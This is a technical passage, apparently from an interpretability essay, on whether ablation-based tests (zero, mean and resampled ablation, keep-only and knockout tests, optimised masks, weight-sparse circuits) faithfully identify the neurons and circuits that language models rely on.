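In a keep-only test, we would have to keep these neurons if we used zero ablation, but with mean ablation we could leave them out without hurting performance. They resemble the fifth neuron in the earlier worked example, which made the same large contribution to the score on every prompt. Both results are correct, because the behaviour depends on the signal being present but not on it varying between prompts.

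The experiment used only 20 questions and one model of 0.6 billion parameters, and other tasks give different results. In a second study, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 131 percent, and replacing their values with those from a different question reduced it by 137 percent, so these neurons do depend on the question.

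### Neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

Zeroing a few units can do far more than lower a margin. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked units by how strongly they reacted to noise in the input, then zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a value of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Across 21 models, it took between 3 and 45 units:

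| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |

After the ablation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered simple questions with rows of backslashes. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing any three of the four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to no more than 25, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

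Most of the critical units are in the down-projection, so they seem to be coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not neurons in the sense of hidden activations. Zeroing a thousand highly ranked units in the projections that feed the hidden layer did much less harm.

These units seem to carry a nearly constant signal. Qin and colleagues found the same ones across different kinds of text and in five languages, as long as the text had more than about ten tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving their activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reversing their sign raised it to 26, still far less than zeroing them did. Perplexity seems to depend more on these activations being large than on their exact values. Mean ablation might therefore preserve what matters, but Qin and colleagues do not appear to have tested it.

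Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, tested replacing activations with their means on a related set of units. They looked for channels in the attention layers and MLPs that were highly active on four prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and a problem in Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of about 1.2 million units reduced accuracy to zero on all four of their benchmarks, while zeroing 90 random units changed little. They had to remove about 10 percent of all units at random to cause the same collapse.

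Accuracy was still zero when Ji and colleagues replaced the 90 units' activations with their mean over the model's response to one of the four prompts, or with their value at the first generated token. This happened even though the units look like good candidates for mean ablation, with activations that are high on average and vary little relative to their size. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on how these activations change from token to token.

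This result is evidence against the idea that the units are just large constants, but it doesn't show what a typical keep-only test would preserve. Ji and colleagues used the same value for every token the model generated, whereas Naganna and colleagues used a separate mean for each position. If a unit is extremely active at only a few positions, a single average over all positions would be wrong at every one of them. Earlier work that Qin and colleagues cite found very large activations at fixed positions.

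The zero scores are also hard to interpret. One benchmark is a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model must have stopped giving answers in the required form. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell to zero on every benchmark, although its perplexity on one set of web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

The arithmetic experiments give some indirect evidence. Nikankin and colleagues held 98.6 percent of the neurons in 16 layers at their means, and the model did not collapse. Any neurons critical to the whole model must have been among those kept, outside the tested layers, or adequately replaced by their means. Shilov and colleagues, who used zeros, had to spare the "always on" neurons to avoid ablating critical ones.

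### How much do faithfulness scores move?

The replacement value is one of several choices that can change a score. The researchers who first described the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 reported that it recovered 87 percent of the intact model's logit difference. They ablated whole attention heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the figure rose to nearly 150 percent, so the logit difference in favour of the right name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the intact model.

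The scores also depend on the order in which the sentences mention the two names, with one order scoring consistently higher. They rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means, reaching the published 87 percent with only about four. Miller and colleagues suspect that a mean over very few prompts still favours particular wrong names, and that this bias disappears with many prompts. If so, a small reference set makes mean ablation behave more like resampling.

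*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a similar dependence on format in circuits that contain 5 percent of GPT-2's connections. A circuit selected on sentences with one order of names had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the other order. The faithfulness of another circuit, selected on sentences about two people, fell from 0.07 to −0.62 when the sentences mentioned three. All of these scores are low, so they are better evidence of how unstable such circuits are than of the model's mechanism.

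The correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation even when a model is completely understood. Miller and colleagues reviewed an experiment on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. In that experiment, the true circuit was the set of connections needed under zero ablation, but the search algorithms used resampling. Some of the needed information was the same on every prompt, so resampling never changed it, and the algorithms seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the definition and the searches, all three algorithms found the true circuit perfectly.

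Later researchers have responded by stating the ablation more explicitly, but have not agreed on a single method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with a rule for replacing everything outside it, which can be resampling, means or optimal constants. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes taking replacement values from another prompt as standard, and normalises the logit difference against a fully ablated model. Arora and colleagues use means over a dataset.

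Some studies repeat their tests with several replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four while searching GPT-2 for attention heads that can take over from others. When it ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, its success score ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means, where 0.5 is chance. A method that accounted for interactions between heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four, so a better ranking can make the choice of replacement less important.

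For MLP neurons, the main patterns that Han and colleagues and Arora and colleagues found also held when they changed the type of ablation. This evidence of robustness is encouraging but incomplete, because those patterns are comparisons between domains or between units, and a comparison can hold under a different ablation even if the number of neurons needed changes.

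## Could a different set of neurons do the same job?

A successful keep-only test shows that one set of neurons is sufficient under one type of ablation. The same layers may contain other sets that would also pass, and the test would not reveal them. The ten duplicate plural neurons described earlier were an extreme case because each was sufficient by itself, and partial redundancy is probably more common.

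### Any two of three

Suppose neurons A, B and C each have an activation of +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, with a mean of 0. The next layer adds them up and clips the sum to the range from −2 to 2. For a plural, mean ablation gives these results:

| Neurons kept | Sum | After clipping | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
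| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three pairs of neurons get a perfect score, and no neuron is in all three. Ablating any one neuron changes nothing, so ranking neurons by single ablations gives them all a score of zero.

In this example, any two sufficient pairs share a neuron. If there were a fourth neuron, D, of the same kind, A and B would be sufficient, and so would C and D, and the two pairs would share no neurons. Disjoint sets like these are closer to separate copies of a mechanism than overlapping sets are, since overlapping sets may be variants of a single mechanism.

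*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats circuits as combinations of AND gates (which need all their inputs), OR gates (which need any one) and ADDER gates (which sum their inputs). The smallest perfectly faithful circuit includes every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, and it doesn't matter which. A model with ten OR gates of three inputs each would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally small and equally faithful circuits. A search for the smallest circuit would find only one of them.

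A knockout test can reveal some of what the chosen set leaves out. In the three-neuron example, ablating A and B leaves a score of 0.5 instead of 0. Arora and colleagues' 200 agreement neurons did well on this test. That is evidence against a separate set that does the whole job, but a different set that overlaps with the 200 could still work.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When 18 neurons are removed, it answers "Simba", the hero. When 18 random neurons are removed from the same layers instead, it still gives "Scar" a probability of 91 percent. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether a different set could do the same job.

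Yavuz studied this in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, which have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For each two-step question, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last position with their activations on a prompt that asks only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counts as flipped if "Simba" then gets a higher logit than "Scar".

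| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer (range) | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer (median) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

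Whenever the full group flipped the answer, a smaller subset of it could too. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

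This link is partly arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 contain three non-overlapping sets that can each flip it. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight chosen from the 12 share at least four. So whether a set looks unique depends on both the neurons and how close the model was to changing its answer.

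Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale and the link with confidence as exploratory. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, and the questions differ in other ways besides their margins. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their logits alone, without checking what the model would write. Four of Qwen's four-neuron subsets for the *Lion King* question made it write "Simba", but all four shared two neurons. The experiment tested only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, so alternatives may exist outside them.

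The experiment also differs from a keep-only test because the rest of the model keeps working, and the patched neurons have to override it. The results therefore show that different neurons can change an answer in the same way, but not that they can each produce the right answer when the others are ablated. Part of the effect was just disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also lowered the margin substantially.

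### Six votes for "an"

Shilov and colleagues ran the same kind of exhaustive analysis as a true keep-only test. They took the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word beginning with a vowel sound after "an", and 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests. In the six layers involved, they set every other neuron to zero except the always-on ones. They then tried all 64 subsets of the six and measured how far each moved the model's predictions. Each layer contains one of the neurons, so the layer number identifies it:

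| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the behaviour by itself, yet the group does almost as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally to one outcome and can partly replace each other. Two of the six neurons match the full group almost exactly, so the search didn't find the smallest sufficient set. The other four do much worse, so the neurons aren't equal copies of each other.

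Other groups have much less redundancy. In the seven-neuron group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing neuron 6,134 in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six together cannot fully replace it. Two groups of similar size can therefore pass the same tests even though one tolerates the loss of any member and the other depends on a single neuron.

### Circuits that barely overlap

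Researchers can't test every subset in a whole language model, but they can search for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for GPT-2 and the "John and Mary" sentences. They used gradient descent to find a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

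The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model, and shared only 96. Each always gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 connections. On eight other tasks, they found pairs of sets with accuracies between 91 and 100 percent and an intersection over union of 5 to 11 percent.

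A knockout test would not have revealed the second set. With the first set removed, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. That remainder still contained all but 96 of the connections in the second set, which has perfect accuracy when run alone. Either some of the 96 missing connections are crucial, or connections outside the second set interfere with it. Either way, a good completeness score is weaker evidence that a set is unique than it seems.

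In 20 searches with the penalty, Chen and colleagues found sets that included 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which belonged to every set. But 20 random sets of the same size would have had none in common, and the model still gets more than 90 percent of the sentences right with those 11 connections alone. It gets 86.7 percent right with just three of them, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. These results give only mixed support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model has no single mechanism for the task, nor even an indispensable core.

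In the full model, removing any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent. The three-neuron example shows a similar pattern. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections from the search, they found no set that did the whole task well. They did find good sets when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks, so the importance of the three connections, even as a group, depends on how broadly one defines the task.

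The overlap between circuits also depends on the criterion for success. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning. The two least similar circuits had an intersection over union of 6 percent when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 34 percent when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for all tokens. A demanding criterion leaves much less room for alternative circuits than a choice between two names, or between "is" and "are".

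They also give a theoretical reason to expect alternatives. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to a circuit's score, the number of possible totals grows extremely fast with the number of connections. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections out of 20, so if all the totals lie between 0 and 100, many must be almost equal. Any two circuits with nearly equal totals give the same answer, unless that answer is borderline. The argument should also apply to neurons, but the experiments tested connections between whole heads and layers, so they don't show how many sets of 200 neurons would pass a keep-only test.

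*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limits of search methods by checking every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways. Circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, so these were not 85 independent mechanisms.

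When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who expects this should explain why.

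They also ask whether it matters that explanations are not unique. Any circuit that works may be enough for predicting or steering a model's behaviour. But someone who wants to know how the model produces its answers needs a reason to prefer one circuit over another, and choosing the smallest is a weak reason when the next smallest has only one more node. For neurons, non-uniqueness also matters in practice, because one sufficient set is enough to preserve a behaviour, but removing the behaviour may require finding every sufficient set.

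### Later layers that compensate

A component can also seem unimportant because later parts of the model make up for its loss when it is ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy.

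Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, we would expect removing it to lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's missing effect, so the model did better without the head.

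One cause is the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this only a rough indication.

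Another cause is that some later neurons partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but which ones varies from prompt to prompt. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases studied.

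Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such cancellation is the general explanation, and that the compensating components are not backups that switch on after damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations in steps from the normal value to the value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough and then start to act. But for most of the later units tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

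contribution = c + γλ.

Here λ is 1 at the core's normal activation and −1 at the opposite one, while c and γ are constants for each unit. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, which means that the unit pushes less against the verdict, or more towards it, as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the results at steps in between. Ahmad and colleagues chose these units because the units' output vectors relate to words for truth and falsity. They also tested GPT-2 on the "John and Mary" sentences, where seven of the ten attention heads that their method could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Other tasks may still involve real backups.

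Both kinds of self-repair can distort a ranking of single neurons. Suppose neuron A adds 1.0 to the right answer and later neurons cancel 0.7 of it, while neuron B adds 0.4 and nothing cancels it. Ablating one neuron at a time scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.4, so B ranks higher. But if a keep-only test holds the cancelling neurons at their means, they can't respond to A, and keeping A would add the full 1.0. The mismatch arises because the ranking measures each neuron's effect in an otherwise intact model, while the test ablates most neurons. A better ranking might therefore find a smaller sufficient set.

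Rushing and Nanda think the problem is worst for borderline components. A few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even if the ranking considerably understates their effects. This is less reassuring when repair is nearly complete, as in the "an" group, where removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect.

### One task learned in two ways

Nobody knows in advance how widely a language model spreads a given computation over its neurons, so we can't easily check whether a keep-only test would detect differences in that spread. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues could control the spread in an experiment on small networks, reported in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026). The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31, where 20 + 15 = 4.

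With standard training, about 84 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up almost unused. In a second version, the researchers rescaled the training signal so that every neuron received the same amount, and nearly all the neurons stayed in use. Both versions represent numbers as angles and add the angles, much like the Clock algorithm proposed for GPT-J. To measure how widely a network spreads the computation, Sager and colleagues calculate

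effective number of neurons = (Σ aₙ)² / Σ aₙ²,

where aₙ is the length of neuron n's vector of outgoing weights. Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2² / 2 = 2. The effective number was about 154 in the concentrated network and 254 in the distributed one. Their accuracies on unseen problems were 99.8 and 97.6 percent.

Sager and colleagues then removed neurons from the first hidden layer in several orders, without retraining:

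| Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while removing 0 to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| Average accuracy while removing 0 to 80%, largest outgoing weights first | 33% | 58% |
| Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50%, most harmful removal first | 23 | 61 |
| Share removable with accuracy of at least 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |
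| Neurons removable with accuracy of at least 90%, least harmful removal first | 191 | 160 |

The second and third rows are knockout tests, and the distributed network tolerates the losses much better than the concentrated one. The last two rows are keep-only tests, where the order of removal matters a lot. The distributed network soon fails if we remove the neurons with the smallest weights first. If we instead choose the least harmful removal each time, 96 neurons are enough for the distributed network and 65 for the concentrated one.

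In wider networks, the sufficient sets are small in both cases. The table shows how many neurons remained just before accuracy fell below 95 percent. The share in use is the effective number divided by the total.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Share in use | Kept, least harmful removal first | Kept, smallest weights removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 2,048 | 17% | 73 | 143 |
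| Distributed | 2,048 | 99.9% | 171 | 1,692 |
| Concentrated transformer | 4,096 | 61% | 140 | 258 |
| Distributed transformer | 4,096 | 99% | 462 | 1,120 |

In the distributed network with 2,048 neurons, practically every neuron is in use, yet 8 percent of them are enough for the task. A small sufficient set therefore doesn't show that only a few neurons carry the computation. The concentrated network needs fewer, at 4 percent, but we couldn't tell from either figure alone which kind of network it came from. In one case, even comparing two networks doesn't distinguish them. A 256-neuron network trained with AdamW, a variant of the usual training algorithm, had 93 percent of its neurons in use but needed only 77 of them, about as many as the 70 needed by a network with 59 percent in use.

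A keep-only test with a good ranking is therefore poor at distinguishing a concentrated computation from a distributed one. Knockout tests and cruder rankings separate the two much better in these networks. The researchers recalculated which removal would do the least harm after every step. This is more thorough than the fixed rankings used for language models, which would probably find larger sets.

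The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers train the network. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues found that 24 percent of the MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and a penalty on large weights. With AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, the figure was 0.9 percent.

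## Does the intact model rely on the neurons that the test keeps?

A keep-only test fixes thousands of neurons at their means, so later layers receive inputs that differ from those in the intact model. The kept neurons may then produce the right answer through a computation that the intact model doesn't use. If several sets of neurons can do the same task, a search may find a different set from the one the intact model relies on.

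The kept neurons can even produce behaviour that the intact model doesn't have. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to the score of "is" over "when" after a male name and subtracts 2 after a female name, while neuron B does the opposite. Each neuron's effect averages zero if male and female names are equally common. In the intact model the two effects cancel, so the name has no effect on this choice. Keeping A and mean-ablating B shifts the model towards "is" after male names and towards "when" after female ones.

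### Finding a solution or building one

How likely this is depends on how researchers choose the set. Most studies of dense models rank neurons by measured or estimated effect, scoring each neuron while the rest of the model works more or less normally. A high score is therefore already some evidence that the intact model's answer depends on that neuron. The pruned model's performance affects how many neurons the researchers keep, but not how they rank them.

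The alternative is to optimise a mask. Each unit gets a switch that is either on or off, and gradient descent adjusts all the switches together to minimise

task loss + c × number of units kept,

where the constant c sets the price of keeping a unit. The search measures the task loss in the pruned model. It therefore rewards any combination that gives the right answers, including combinations that work only because everything else is off. This is a form of training, with one bit to learn per unit.

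There are about 2¹⁵¹⁴ ways to choose 200 neurons from a layer of 14,336, so the choice can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Listing the answers to 100 problems with 1,000 possible answers each takes only about 1,000 bits. A mask over one layer could therefore in principle fit 100 prompts through a lucky combination of neurons, although such a combination may not exist among real neurons. Testing on new prompts would reveal this kind of memorising, but a mask that created a general rule the intact model doesn't use would still pass.

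Ranking has a milder version of the problem. If we score neurons by how much they favour "is" after a male name, A gets +2 and B gets −2, and keeping only the top neuron creates the same artificial behaviour. Ranking by absolute value would keep both. But ranking doesn't involve trying out combinations of neurons, so it is much less likely to select a set that creates the behaviour by accident.

### Masks over random weights

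The clearest evidence that masking can create a solution comes from untrained networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) applied masks to the random initial weights of image classifiers. Without a mask, these networks classify handwritten digits with about 10 percent accuracy, which is chance. Masks from pruning trained copies of the networks raised accuracy to nearly 40 percent, and a better rule for choosing the mask raised it to 80 percent, without changing any of the remaining weights.

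Optimising the mask directly works even better. One method gives each weight a probability of being kept and trains only those probabilities. It reached 65.4 percent accuracy on the photographs of CIFAR-10, compared with 24 percent for the simpler rule. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) then found masks that made a random network match a trained dense one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the approach to translation and explored giving every layer the same random weights but a different mask. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), which summarises the theory and experiments, pruning a random network may be as good as training its weights if the pruning method is good enough.

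These results show that success after pruning doesn't prove that the original network could do the task. But the masks switch individual weights on and off, which gives them far more freedom than a mask over neurons. An MLP layer in Llama-3-8B has 176 million weights but only 14,336 neurons. The results therefore don't show that someone could find an arithmetic circuit in a Llama with random weights by choosing neurons.

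Masks can also find real circuits. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues optimised masks over the connections between components and recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs. Compiled models are a favourable case, though, because they contain little besides their programs, which leaves few other components that a mask could combine into a different circuit.

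### Training a model with few connections

An optimised mask is central to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025, ICML 2026), by Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

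The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations. Here are five of them:

| Task | Options |
|---|---|
| Close a string | Single or double quotation mark |
| Close a flat or a nested list | One square bracket or two |
| Continue a line about a variable, depending on whether it is a set or a string | .add or += |
| Open a file, judging by its name | Read or write mode |
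| Continue the first line of a loop | "in" for a for-loop, a colon for a while-loop |

For each task, they optimised a mask over nodes throughout the model. The nodes were neurons, the internal channels of attention heads, and the coordinates that each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They set every node that the mask removed to its mean over the pretraining data. They searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right option.

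These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

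Such circuits pass both basic tests. They can do the task when every other node is set to its mean, and removing only the circuit from the model severely damages performance.

The circuit for lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the unpruned model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence than a high score on the task, because the search had not optimised the mask to reproduce errors.

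Sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Making the weights sparser yields smaller circuits but a less capable model. Enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed yields both smaller circuits and a more capable model, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra training compute a "terrible cost" of a method whose great advantage is that it guarantees sparse interactions.

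Smaller circuits seem to come from training under the constraint, not merely from having fewer weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned the weights of trained vision transformers and found that their circuits usually got larger.

The size of the circuit found depends partly on the search method. Optimised masks found much smaller circuits than selecting the nodes with the highest gradient attributions, at every level of loss. Optimisation may be better at finding the computation the intact model uses, or it may construct a smaller one that the intact model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues also tuned the search settings over 256 runs for each model and task, then fitted a scale and a shift to the pruned model's logits, though they were unsure whether this fitting was justified in general.

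### Small, readable and unfaithful

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. But they think mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible for nodes picked without regard to the result, but an optimiser selects nodes for performance under ablation, so it may find the rare cases where those states help.

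Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The critique uses three tasks:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | when leo ran to the beach, | he |
| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him |
| Choose a question mark or a full stop | why do you want that key | Question mark |

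Much of the original result held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and they were smaller by a lesser factor. Drori then compared the circuits with the intact models and found four kinds of mismatch.

In one deliberately meaningless task, "is" should follow a sentence about a male name and "when" should follow one about a female name. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model gave the target word a typical probability of more than 95 percent. The meaningless task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes for a similar result. But since the method found a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it could also find a wrong circuit for a real behaviour.

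Attention could also work differently in the circuit. In the intact model, one head attends from the last word to the name, as we would expect if it retrieves the name's gender. In the circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still performs the task because the mask kept only channels that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. The circuit therefore omits the intact model's method of locating the name.

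Some nodes represented different things after pruning. One node in the first layer was positive on male names in the intact model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning, so the intact model couldn't have used it to tell them apart.

The fourth mismatch appeared on sentences unlike those used for the search. In the two-name task, the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. A model could get these right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right pronoun. One of the intact models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77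 runs reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

Drori traces part of the problem to the final rescaling of the residual stream, which also causes some self-repair. Suppose the stream in the intact model has a length of 10, with a component of 4 towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 reduces that component to 0.4. If pruning cuts the component to 1 but shrinks the whole stream to 2, the component is 0.5 after rescaling, so a quarter of the original signal has more influence than all of it did before. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the intact model, reaching a given loss took much larger circuits. Fixing them improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so rescaling isn't the only cause.

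These models were tiny, with at most 1.4 million nonzero weights. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori aims the critique at the pruning method and says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

A commenter under the post, apparently from the OpenAI team, praised the work and did not dispute its main finding. The commenter called the evidence on changed nodes and attention patterns very crisp, but was surprised about zero ablation, since "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", and asked what would happen in models trained without the rescaling step.

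Another comment on Drori's post suggests a remedy. The commenter had seen similar effects with a different way of decomposing models and suspected, without having checked, that they might also affect recent work on neurons. A search that can choose exactly which nodes to ablate can remove one half of a cancelling pair and keep the other, as in the example of A and B. The proposed test lets an adversary choose which of the unkept nodes to ablate and which to leave working, so as to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on B being ablated would fail if the adversary left B working. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

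### Checks on a kept set

Several checks can help to tell whether a kept set reflects the intact model:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out prompts | A set that fits only the prompts used to choose it | A general solution that the search has built |
| Knock the set out of the intact model | A route on which the model doesn't depend | Neurons that matter, but in a different way |
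| Compare errors as well as correct answers | A set that does better than the model, or fails differently | Two methods that make the same errors |
| Compare the kept neurons' activations before and after ablation | Neurons that change roles | Changes in how later layers use the same activations |
| Run the same search on random weights or a meaningless task | A search that succeeds whatever the model has learned | A wrong circuit for a real ability |

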